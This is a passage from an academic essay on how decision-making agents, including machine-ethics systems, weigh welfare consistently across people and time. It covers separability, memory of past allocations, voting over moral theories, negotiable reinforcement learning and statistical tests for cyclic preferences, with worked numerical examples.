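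*Decision Theory*, like Gustafsson, objects that a resolute agent acts against its own preferences. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, that concern should already be part of how it values the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson largely accept this in their reply. They argue that ignoring the result of the coin toss would destroy the benefit of having given people a fair chance, so an agent that cares about fair chances has a reason to follow the result even after the coin has landed. In the clinic, treating B would then be worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 from treating A. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and toss the coin.

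This solution depends on how much fairness is worth. If it were worth only 0.8, the agent would still prefer the toss at the start, by 3.2 to 3. But once B had won, the agent would prefer to treat A, by 3 to 2.8. This problem doesn't arise in Bradley and Stefánsson's example, because keeping the promise gives up very little. When the patients' gains differ more, an agent may still need to be resolute.

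Resoluteness can also seem absurd. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if at midnight they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but the money arrives before they have to drink it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think a rational person would drink it, while many others find this hard to believe. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to treat A or B has a better reason to keep to its plan, because B never had a real chance if the agent was always going to treat A. The person in the puzzle keeps the million whether or not they drink.

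*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to pick the option with fairer chances beforehand and then switch to the one with the fairer result. The experiment also studied whether subjects wanted to commit themselves and how they planned for each contingency. The results strongly supported the explanation that people consistently follow a principle that does not judge options only by their consequences, rather than that they switch out of naivety.

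### Separability and addition

The ledger agent must know both patients' totals, but it can ignore everyone else's. Its ranking is separable, meaning that the agent can judge a choice without knowing the welfare of anyone the choice does not affect. Not every reasonable ranking has this property. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by total welfare minus the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. It must choose between giving A and B 5 each and giving A 4 and B 9, and neither option affects a third person, C.

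| Option | Score if C has 5 | Score if C has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A has 5, B has 5 | 15 − 0 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| A has 4, B has 9 | 18 − 5 = 13 | 23 − 6 = 17 |

The agent prefers the equal division if C has 5 and the unequal one if C has 10, so it cannot decide between A and B without finding out how much C has.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability leads to addition under fairly general conditions. The ranking must be continuous, which means that tiny changes in welfare cannot suddenly reverse a clear preference. There must be at least three people whose welfare matters, and every group of them must be separable from the rest. The ranking then follows a sum,

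W = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ is the first person's welfare and f₁ is the value the agent places on it.

The proof uses one person's welfare to measure another's. Suppose B's welfare falls from 30 to 25. Raising A's from 10 to 12 would exactly offset that fall, and so would raising A's from 12 to 15 or C's from 40 to 41. Because of separability, the size of the rise needed for A or C does not depend on the other's welfare.

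If A goes down one step, from 15 to 12, and C goes up one, from 40 to 41, the outcome is as good as before, because A's loss is as bad as B's fall and C's gain makes up for that fall. One person's step up always cancels another's step down, so the ranking depends only on the sum of the steps. Continuity lets the steps be as small as necessary. With only two people, no third person's welfare can serve as the measure, and separability does not guarantee a sum.

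Additive functions can still favour the badly off, and the ledger agent's ten choices are consistent with one such function. If each patient's total x has a value of −1/(1 + x)³, the sum of these values favours the same patient as the ledger in every week. Leximin itself is separable but not continuous, because any gain to the worse-off patient, however small, outweighs any loss to the other.

### Agents that each see one case

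Suppose many copies of an agent each decide one case, with no shared record. If a case can involve any group of people, the copies can follow a common social ordering only if every group is separable. Under Debreu's conditions, the ordering must then be additive.

The copies must also use the same weights. Suppose one copy counts a unit of benefit to a child twice as much as a unit to an adult, and another counts them equally. The first accepts a proposal that gives children 2 units and takes 3 from adults, because 2 × 2 − 3 = +1. The second accepts one that gives adults 2.5 units and takes 2 from children, because 2.5 − 2 = +0.5. Together they leave the children where they started and the adults 0.5 units worse off, even though each copy followed an additive rule perfectly.

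When the same people return, adding across people is not enough. A copy that values each patient's total, x, at −1/(1 + x)³ must know x to apply the formula, and a learning agent may need a memory for the same reason. If the case file gives each patient's total, the file serves as the ledger. Without information about the past, the copies' rule must also be additive across decisions, so each unit of benefit to a patient must have the same weight every week. Ten copies would treat A ten times if the weights were equal, and B ten times if B's benefits had twice the weight of A's. Fixed weights could produce totals of 12 and 12 only if the copies happened to break ties that way.

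A lottery can partly replace the missing memory. If each copy treats A with a probability of 40 percent, each patient's expected gain is 12. But the copies will treat A exactly four times in only about a quarter of ten-week periods, and in some periods one patient will gain far more than the other.

Small harms are another problem for agents that see one case at a time. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, also in the *Dynamic Choice* entry, a person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up pays $10,000 and increases an electric current by too little to notice, but the highest settings cause excruciating pain. If a thousand copies of an agent each decided on one step and counted only noticeable harm, all of them would accept. They could follow an additive rule that counts each step as a thousandth of the final pain, but someone would need to know the final pain to calculate that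 share.

### How far back to look

A ledger that keeps every old entry can do harm. Suppose the ledger agent takes over from the maximizer after ten weeks, when A has 30 and B has nothing. It will treat B for the next fifteen weeks, even if A has an emergency during that time and would gain 20 from a treatment while B would gain only 2. A less extreme rule would treat A in the emergency, but the old totals could still influence every decision.

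The case against counting the past is strongest for people who have died. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, and is deciding whether to create a life with a welfare of 50. The new life raises the average if earlier people averaged 40 and lowers it if they averaged 60. Derek Parfit found it absurd that research on ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have a child. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson formalized this objection as a condition that the welfare of the dead cannot affect how an agent ranks the remaining options. Additive rankings meet this condition because the dead contribute the same amount to every option.

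This argument doesn't settle how to treat living people's pasts. Some philosophers think equality concerns whole lives, so a benefit from thirty years ago counts as much as one from last week. Others object that this could justify neglecting someone who is suffering now but had a happy youth. Old records are also less reliable. A patient who has just moved to the area may be recorded as having received nothing and go ahead of patients who have actually received less.

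But a short memory can also produce unfairness. Suppose an agent treats one of two patients each week, and each treatment gives patient A 3 units of benefit and patient B 2. If the agent remembers only last week, it will treat whichever patient it did not treat then. After ten weeks A will have 15 units and B will have 10, and after a hundred weeks A will have 150 and B will have 100. The agent can't see this growing gap because each week it remembers looks fair. If it kept a full record and used it to even out the totals, both patients would have 120 units after a hundred weeks.

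An agent can avoid part of this choice by measuring how patients are doing now. If an old treatment still helps A, A's present health will reflect it, so the agent doesn't need to remember the treatment. It still needs a record of benefits whose effects have faded, if they matter at all, and of chances and promises, which a medical examination cannot detect.

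## How machine ethics builds agents that weigh welfare

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral judgment into software. Their designs differ in what an agent carries over from one case to the next. Some agents score every case by the same rule and store nothing between cases. Others keep a budget of votes, a set of shifting weights, or a record of what each person has received.

### One score from a million voters

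In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed automating moral choices by consulting the public in advance. Their example is a self-driving car with failed brakes that must hit one group or another. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that shows two possible outcomes of such an accident and asks which the car should choose. The system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as how many pregnant women or dogs would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. It estimates the weight each visitor gives each feature, averages the weights across visitors, and picks the outcome whose features have the highest weighted sum.

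A car might face any combination of outcomes, so the researchers wanted its choices to be stable, meaning that if the system picks an outcome from a long list, it should still pick that outcome when some of the others are removed. Borda's points method can fail this test. In their example, half the voters rank five outcomes in the order x, u, v, y, w, and half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, x beats y by 6 to 5. Without u and v, first place is worth 2 points, and y beats x by 3 to 2.

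They proved that Borda's method is stable if every vote comes from one underlying score for each outcome, plus random variation that is the same size for all outcomes. For any two places in a ranking, the outcome with the higher score is then more likely to take the better one, whatever else is on the list, so the outcome with the highest score always wins. The two camps in the example don't fit this pattern, but averaging the weights forces the public's views to fit it.

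Averaging can also overrule a majority. If one voter's weights put x ahead of y by 3 points, and two other voters' weights each put y ahead by 1, the average puts x ahead by a third of a point. This seems to have mattered little in practice. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged score agreed with an estimated Borda count over the voters' separate models in 98.2 percent of choices between two outcomes and 95.1 percent of choices among ten. The researchers suggest that several models, instead of one average, might be more accurate, but their stability proof would not cover such a mixture. (*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds further conditions that a good voting rule should meet.)

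Because the score is a weighted sum, it implies fixed exchange rates between kinds of victim, so the rate between A and B times the rate between B and C always equals the rate between A and C. These rates may still be wrong. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of kidney patient, and used the answers to break ties in a kidney exchange algorithm. Noothigattu and colleagues object that those weights measure how often people prefer one type to another. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable.

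### Moral theories as voters

Designers may be unsure which moral theory an agent should follow. The philosopher William MacAskill treats this as an election in which each theory's share of the vote is its credence, the probability that it is correct. For theories that rank options without quantifying the differences between them, he proposed a version of Borda's method.

Suppose the health charity's agent has a credence of 0.6 in the view that it should help the most severely ill first, and 0.4 in the view that it should produce the most healthy years. Nursing would yield 100 healthy years and physiotherapy 150. With only these two programmes available, nursing wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then someone proposes a small check-up programme that would yield 120 healthy years.

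| Programme | Points for severity (credence 0.6) | Points for healthy years (credence 0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Physiotherapy | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Check-ups | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Adding the check-ups to the list moves the money from nursing to physiotherapy, even though both theories rank the check-ups below physiotherapy. A defender of the rule can reply that the longer list adds information, because when a theory places a third programme between two others, the gap between those two is probably larger. But anyone who can submit proposals can then change the result by adding one that has no chance of winning. A designer could prevent such reversals by scoring every programme the agent might ever meet and keeping those scores, although the ranking would still depend on whether the designer had listed check-ups as one programme or as ten.

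Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied voting to agents that make a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their agents moved around a small grid in a version of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism counted every harm, and a rule-based theory counted only harm the agent caused.

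In the first design, Nash voting, each moral theory has a limited number of votes for the whole run, and a separate learning program decides how to use them. At each step, the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. When a run had only one trolley problem, neither program had a reason to save votes, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When a second trolley problem followed, with an unknown number of people at risk, the programs used fewer votes on a first problem with low stakes, and the number of people began to affect the agent's choice.

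Nash voting therefore depends on history, but only on how many votes each theory has spent, not on what people have received. If the severity theory uses up its budget on Monday, a severely ill patient may lose out on Tuesday for a reason unrelated to any patient. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, without having tested it, that a program might steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has so much at stake that it spends all its votes.

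The design also failed to produce compromises between the two theories. In one test, the agent could push a man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. When more than two people were on the main track, diverting the trolley was the second-best option under both theories, but the agent almost never did so.

Their second design, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. It scores each action under each theory, divides each score by how widely that theory's scores typically vary, and adds the results, weighted by credence. This agent did compromise, and its choices depended on how many people were at risk even with a single trolley. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a great many people, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, even though it never pressed the button.

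A simplified calculation with their payoffs shows why. Diverting the trolley has a penalty of 1 under each theory. Doing nothing has a penalty of 1 per person on the track under utilitarianism and no penalty under the rule-based theory. Pressing the button has a penalty of 300 under utilitarianism and 10 under the rule-based theory. Suppose the theories have equal credence, and the track holds 3 people in half of the training cases and 11 in the other half.

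| With 11 people on the track | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of utilitarian scores | 3.6 | 140 |
| Typical spread of rule-based scores | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Utilitarian vote for diverting | 10 ÷ 3.6 = 2.8 | 10 ÷ 140 = 0.07 |
| Rule-based vote against diverting | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 1 ÷ 4.5 = 0.22 |
| Decision | Divert | Do nothing |

Once the spreads have settled, a variance-voting agent maximizes one weighted sum, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. But copies trained in different environments would decide the same cases differently. One unit of rule-based harm equals about 7 units of utilitarian harm for the copy trained without the button, and about 31 for the copy trained with it.

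*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same weakness. Option x gives two people costs of 2 and 4, option y gives them 4 and 2, and option z gives them 3 each. A rule divides each person's cost by the range of costs that person could face, then adds the results. Options x and y tie at 3. If z's costs change to 1 and 8, x scores 4/3 and y scores 5/3, so x now beats y even though only z has changed.

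### Weights that follow predictions

Harsanyi's theorem gives each person a fixed weight but assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Andrew Critch dropped this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), for an agent that serves several principals (people or organisations with their own goals and beliefs). In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell characterized the Pareto optimal plans. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs. To follow such a plan, the agent must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has since observed.

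Suppose two principals start with equal weights. The first gives an event a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.2, and the event occurs. The agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both products by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a second, independent event occurs to which the principals gave the same probabilities as before, the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. If their probabilities for the second event were reversed, the weights return to 0.5 each. The order of independent events does not affect the final weights, because the agent multiplies the same numbers.

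Critch and Russell illustrate the benefit with a robot that shares out a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan in advance. No fixed weights can produce this plan, because roughly equal weights always lead to a split, and very unequal weights give the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour.

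The robot follows one plan that it could have written down at the start, and it never needs to reconsider its starting welfare weights. Someone who saw only who got the cake would conclude that those weights changed from day to day. The robot does need to remember earlier days, because a copy that didn't would go back to splitting the cake.

But the plan is hard to defend as a way of distributing welfare. It produces 30 units in total whatever the colour of the cake, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. If half of all cakes are red, each will average 15. Two companies might reasonably accept such a bet in a contract, but a patient should not lose care because of a poor forecast.

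The loser also has a reason to back out once the cake arrives. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the principals' willingness to honour them after the implicit bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent on these principles and studied how it behaved in a simple environment.

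### Weights that follow the clock

Weights can also shift even when everyone agrees about the facts, if some people are more patient than others. A discount factor is the share of its value that a benefit keeps for each step of delay. Suppose an agent serves a patient objective with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with 0.5. At every step it can produce either 1 unit for the patient objective or 3 for the impatient one. It starts with equal weights and plans ahead.

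| Step | Patient weight | Impatient weight | Ratio | Value of 1 patient unit | Value of 3 impatient units | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Impatient |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Impatient |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 0.75 | Patient |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.83 | 0.729 | 0.375 | Patient |

The ratio of the weights grows about 5.8-fold in three steps, so the plan requires different choices at different steps even though the options stay the same. A fixed reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot represent this plan. An agent with equal weights in its reward would choose the 3 units every time and so abandon its own plan at step 2.

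In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis (2023) showed from general axioms that consistently combining objectives with different time preferences requires a reward that depends on the past as well as the present (a "non-Markovian" reward). He also proposed a way to combine them that adds one parameter for each objective.

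Following the plan keeps the agent consistent, but the impatient objective soon counts for almost nothing. After ten steps, the other objective outweighs it by about 357 to 1. This is perverse if the objectives stand for two groups of patients and one group is impatient because its needs are urgent. Giving both groups the same discount factor would keep the ratio of their weights fixed, but it would overrule at least one group's view of delay.

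### Whole lives or separate moments

Agents that serve several principals or objectives can still add up each one's benefits. An agent also needs memory if its objective depends on how people's totals compare. Suppose it maximizes the product of two groups' accumulated welfare and can give 2 units to either group. If the totals so far are 2 and 8, helping the first group gives 4 × 8 = 32 and helping the second gives 2 × 10 = 20, so the agent should help the first. If the totals are 8 and 2, it should help the second.

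No separate reward for each step can reproduce this, because a gain of 2 to the first group raises the product by 2 times the second group's total, which earlier decisions have determined. The usual remedy is to include the running totals in the description of the current situation, as the clinic's ledger did. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then work in principle, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly. Ten groups with whole-number totals from 0 to 100 have about 10²⁰ possible combinations, so the agent must generalize from a tiny fraction of them.

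The agent in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) doesn't need these totals. At each moment, it combines everyone's present welfare into one number, such as the average, the lowest level or the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product). It then adds these numbers up over time, giving later ones less weight. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a nearly optimal policy exists if the agent has a sufficiently accurate model of how its actions affect society.

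The two approaches can rank the same histories differently. The table ignores discounting and gives each group's welfare in two successive periods.

| History | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum of the two geometric means | Product of the groups' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 always ahead | 4, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Taking turns | 4, then 1 | 1, then 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
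| Steady equality | 2.4, then 2.4 | 2.4, then 2.4 | 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 | 4.8 × 4.8 = 23.04 |

An agent that scores each moment separately prefers steady equality, and it ranks taking turns and leaving the same group behind twice equally. An agent that scores each group's total over time prefers taking turns. Both agents are consistent, so a designer has to choose between them on moral grounds.

### Leaving some options unranked

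In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) drew a more radical conclusion from the cycles in population ethics. He argued that if no complete ranking respects all our strong moral intuitions, a system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives should leave some options unranked or divide its confidence among several complete rankings.

The impossibility theorems set a minimum for how uncertain the system must be. In the mere addition paradox, every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgments about populations A, A+ and B. The probabilities that a coherent system assigns to each judgment being wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. Eckersley proved lower bounds of this kind for known theorems.

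An agent can also use a partial ranking to decide when to defer to a person. Suppose the charity's directors agree only that a healthy year for a severely ill patient counts between 1.2 and 2 times as much as one for a moderately disabled patient. If nursing would yield 100 years and physiotherapy 110, the agent can fund nursing, because even the lowest weight makes those 100 years count as 120. If physiotherapy would yield 250, the agent can fund physiotherapy. If physiotherapy would yield 150, the better choice depends on the exact weight, so the agent refers the case to an official.

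Patients go without treatment while the official decides, however, and in an emergency such as the trolley problem, waiting is itself one of the options. Deferral doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose one official would choose 100 years of nursing over as many as 190 of physiotherapy, and another over no more than 130. If a case of 100 against 150 comes first and goes to the first official, the agent can infer that a year of nursing counts for at least 1.5 of physiotherapy, and will later choose nursing without asking in a case of 100 against 140. If the case with 140 comes first and goes to the second official, the agent will infer that a year of nursing counts for at most 1.4 of physiotherapy, and will later choose physiotherapy in the case with 150. As in List's model of precedent, each record is consistent, but who gets treatment depends on the order of the cases.

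An agent that divides its confidence among complete rankings has other ways to act, but each has a drawback. It can draw a ranking at random for every case, but it will then treat identical patients differently. It can draw one ranking and keep it, which makes its decisions consistent but ignores the uncertainty it was designed to represent. If it scores each option by its average across the rankings, it again has a single complete ranking, which must contradict one of the original judgments.

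Noothigattu and colleagues suggest letting ethical or legal principles decide the cases they cover and using the public's score for the rest. This always produces an answer, but the choices can form a cycle even when the principles and the score are each consistent. Suppose the score gives 1,500 points to saving a million fingers, 1,200 to saving 1,000 arms and 1,000 to saving one life, and the only legal principle is that a life takes priority over any number of fingers. The principle then ranks the life above the fingers, while the score ranks the fingers above the arms and the arms above the life. Designers can prevent this by combining the principle and the score into one complete ranking beforehand, for example by moving the fingers to the bottom.

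In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) found another way that following stated principles can fail. Suppose a charity's constitution regulates both what its agent funds and the rule the agent uses to decide. In a normal week, the agent must fund nursing by applying the rule "always fund nursing". During an outbreak, it must fund check-ups by applying the rule "always fund check-ups". Every week has a permissible decision, but the agent needs one rule for all weeks. Only the rule "fund nursing in normal weeks and check-ups in outbreaks" gives the right result every week, and the constitution never permits that rule. An agent that uses it therefore violates the constitution every week, even though it funds the right service.

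Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. It cannot arise when a single principle settles every case and concerns either only the procedure or only which result should follow from each situation. But it can reappear when designers rank several principles by priority, even if each concerns only the procedure.

### Beyond toy problems

Researchers have tested few of these designs in realistic conditions. Ecoffet and Lehman tested theirs on grids with one or two trolleys, and Desai and colleagues used a similarly simple setting. The Moral Machine asked real people about imaginary accidents, and each person gave only about 14 answers on average. In a simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues with 20 voters, even 30 answers from each voter produced the correct winner only 84 percent of the time.

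Their approach has come closer to practical use at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that delivers donated food to hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90 percent of their choices. This test measures how well the models match people's judgments about single cases, not whether a long series of deliveries is fair. The same pantries need food again and again, so similar donations would keep going to the same places unless the designers included past deliveries among the models' features.

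The most widely used designs come from engineering. Hall and colleagues list internet traffic control, scheduling in mobile phone base stations and air traffic slot allocation as large-scale examples of fair allocation. Many networks use proportional fairness, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of what users receive, and so favours the same outcome as maximizing the product. A typical base station divides the speed it could give each phone now by that phone's recent average speed, and serves the phone with the highest ratio. A phone that could get 4 units and has averaged 1 goes ahead of one that could get 6 and has averaged 3. The averages are a short-term record of what each phone has received, and the weights come from a single function. But data speeds are much easier to measure and compare than welfare.

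Hall and colleagues want to apply the same methods to decisions with larger effects on people, and they describe initial results and many open problems. One of their examples is a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity from its customers' solar panels. The operator could minimize the total power it turns away, minimize the largest cut to any customer, or apply proportional fairness. If minimizing the total always means cutting the same household because of its location on the grid, that household will lose income every sunny day. An operator that measures the results over time can make up for this later, but only if its objective includes each household's past losses as well as today's cut.

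## How inconsistency is detected in a record of choices

An outsider usually cannot inspect the rule behind an agent's decisions, but may be able to get a list of the decisions. In economics, an agent's revealed preference is the preference its choices imply, whatever the agent says. The right test for inconsistency depends on whether the record contains choices between pairs of options, exchange rates, or divisions of a budget.

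### Counting cycles

If the charity's agent compares five programmes two at a time, it makes ten decisions. A diagram of these decisions has a dot for each programme and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, so any cycle appears as a loop of arrows. When the agent has compared every pair, a longer cycle implies a cycle among three programmes, so checking triples is enough.

| Programme | Beats | Wins |
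|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | A, D, E | 3 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | none | 0 |

With many programmes, counting wins is quicker than tracing arrows. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one programme beats the other two. A programme with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. That gives 3 triples each for A, B and C and 0 for D and E, so nine of the ten triples have no cycle. The tenth is the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

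Whether one cycle is a lot depends on how many would occur by chance. An agent that flips a coin for every pair produces cycles in 1 of 4 triples on average, or 2.5 of the 10 here. The charity's agent produced only one, but random choices would produce one cycle or none in 23 percent of such records.

A short record without cycles is weak evidence of consistency, because chance can produce one. If a coin flip decided each choice between two options, the record would have no cycles 75 percent of the time with three options, 12 percent with five, 2 percent with six and 0.2 percent with seven. A function for the statistics program R, described in R Documentation's *circular*, counts the cyclic triples and calculates how likely the result would be by chance. Its usual approximation may be inaccurate with fewer than eight options.

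The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from having a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes two agents that prefer larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception each. The first prefers 0 to 2, which creates a single cycle, through 1. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 cycles, one through each number in between. Yet reversing one decision would give either agent a ranking. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, questioned counting triples and proposed instead finding the smallest number of decisions that would have to be reversed to obtain a ranking. By that measure both agents score 1, and so does the charity's agent, although reversing any of its three decisions among A, B and C would work. The smallest number is hard to compute for long lists.

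An agent can produce more cycles than coin flips would without having cyclic preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider an agent that draws a new ranking for every comparison. If it is equally likely to draw ABC, BCA or CAB, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The chance of a cycle is then (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for coin flips. They prove that 1/3 is the highest possible chance for this kind of agent. They also warn that an agent may produce few cycles even if it has no stable ranking.

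### Repeated choices

If a tester puts each pair to the agent many times to average out slips, two standard tests interpret the resulting percentages differently.

Weak stochastic transitivity fits an agent that has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. If it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must also choose A over C at least half the time. The test treats every minority choice as an error, even when the agent makes it 49 percent of the time.

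A random utility model assumes that the agent has several rankings, each free of cycles, and that its choices vary because it uses different rankings at different times. It treats none of the choices as errors. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If the agent chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, at least 80 percent of its rankings must therefore put A above C. In symbols, with P(A, B) as the probability of choosing A over B,

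P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Researchers call this the triangle inequality. It must hold for every three options, taken in any order. With five options or fewer, a mixture of rankings can explain the percentages whenever all the triangle inequalities hold. With six or more, further conditions must also hold.

The two tests can disagree. In an example by Regenwetter and his co-authors, two students repeatedly offer their advisers a choice between two of three meeting places.

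| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |

The first adviser always chose the place closest to where she was teaching. On Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays she taught beside a different place each day, so she had three different rankings, none of which contained a cycle. The second adviser could not have been choosing by distance. Someone who was closer to A than B 90 percent of the time, and closer to B than C 90 percent of the time, would have chosen A over C at least 80 percent of the time. He could, however, have had one ranking and been careless when choosing between A and C.

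Choosing between these tests is partly a moral decision when an agent allocates care. The first adviser's pattern is harmless for meetings, but it would be unfair to patients if their ranking depended only on the day or something equally irrelevant. A stricter test is more suitable where every case should get the same treatment. Wasson and colleagues used one that requires the agent to follow a single ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair.

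If an agent is nearly indifferent between three options, its majority choices can form a cycle by chance, even after many repetitions. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the inequalities together, with methods designed for data that lie just outside the permitted region. They note that when other researchers used the correct method on the best-known experiment on cyclic preferences, only one violation remained statistically significant. Letting the agent answer that it has no preference also helps, because a forced choice can make a tie look like a cycle. With some language models, a tester can read the probability of each possible answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

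Critics object that these tests usually treat an agent's choices as independent when they often are not. Asking each question twice in the same session provides another check. If an agent has one ranking and makes independent mistakes with probability e on every pair, its two answers will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Its answers comparing three options in pairs will form a cycle with probability e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), so cycles should be half as common as disagreements. If an agent contradicts itself on 18 percent of repeated questions, mistakes alone would explain cycles in 9 percent of triples, but not in 20 percent.

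Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, use repetition to decide which choices to trust. Their procedure, developed for decisions about treating laryngeal cancer, starts with the pairs that the judge decided the same way every time. It then adds the other majority choices, clearest first, and overrules any that contradict the ranking so far. If the unanimous choices already form a cycle, the procedure stops, because careless errors are unlikely to explain the cycle.

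### Multiplying exchange rates around a loop

An agent's exchange rates between groups should multiply to 1 around any loop that returns to the starting group. Suppose an agent treats one unit for group A as equal to two for B, one for B as equal to two for C, and one for C as equal to half a unit for A. The product is 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, so the rates are inconsistent. The first two imply that one unit for A equals four for C, but the third implies that it equals two.

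This agent can lose half of a benefit through trades it considers even. If it starts with two units for A, it will accept four for C instead, then two for B, and finally one for A. A product below 1 is equally a fault, because trading in the other direction causes the same losses. If the record gives a rate for every pair of groups, checking every loop of three groups is enough.

Measured rates are never exact, so a product close to 1 is usually good enough. But small errors compound quickly. If each of three rates is 25 percent too high, the product is 1.95.

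Rates that vary with quantity are a more serious complication, because an agent that applies one formula consistently can still fail the test. Suppose an agent values each unit for A at 10 points, the first unit for B at 6, the second unit for B at 4, and each unit for C at 3. One unit for A equals two for B, since 10 = 6 + 4. One unit for B equals two for C, since 6 = 3 + 3. One unit for C equals 0.3 units for A. The product is 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 instead of 1, because the calculation uses the value of B's first unit for both of B's units.

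A tester can avoid this by using the quantity from each answer in the next question. After finding that one unit for A equals two for B, the tester should ask how many units for C equal *two* units for B. The answer is 3⅓, which is worth exactly one unit for A, so the three comparisons are consistent. The groups' starting welfare must also stay the same throughout, since a group may deserve more weight when it is worse off.

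An agent can pass this test at every moment and still be inconsistent over time. In the earlier example in which four approved decisions left group 3 worse off and nobody better off, the agent had a single set of weights before each step, so its rates always multiplied to 1. The inconsistency came from how the weights changed. Detecting it requires measuring the rates at different levels of welfare and checking them against the curl condition.

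### Budget choices and GARP

Some agents divide a budget between groups. Suppose a unit of benefit costs 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and an agent with a budget of 10 gives A 2 units and B 4. Later the costs are swapped, and the agent, again with a budget of 10, gives A 4 units and B 2. Each time, the other allocation would have cost only 8, leaving 2 to spend on more benefit for either group. If the agent always prefers more benefit for either group, no fixed ranking of allocations can explain both choices, so they are inconsistent.

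| | Cost of giving 2 and 4 | Cost of giving 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First budget | 10 (chosen) | 8 |
| Second budget | 8 | 10 (chosen) |

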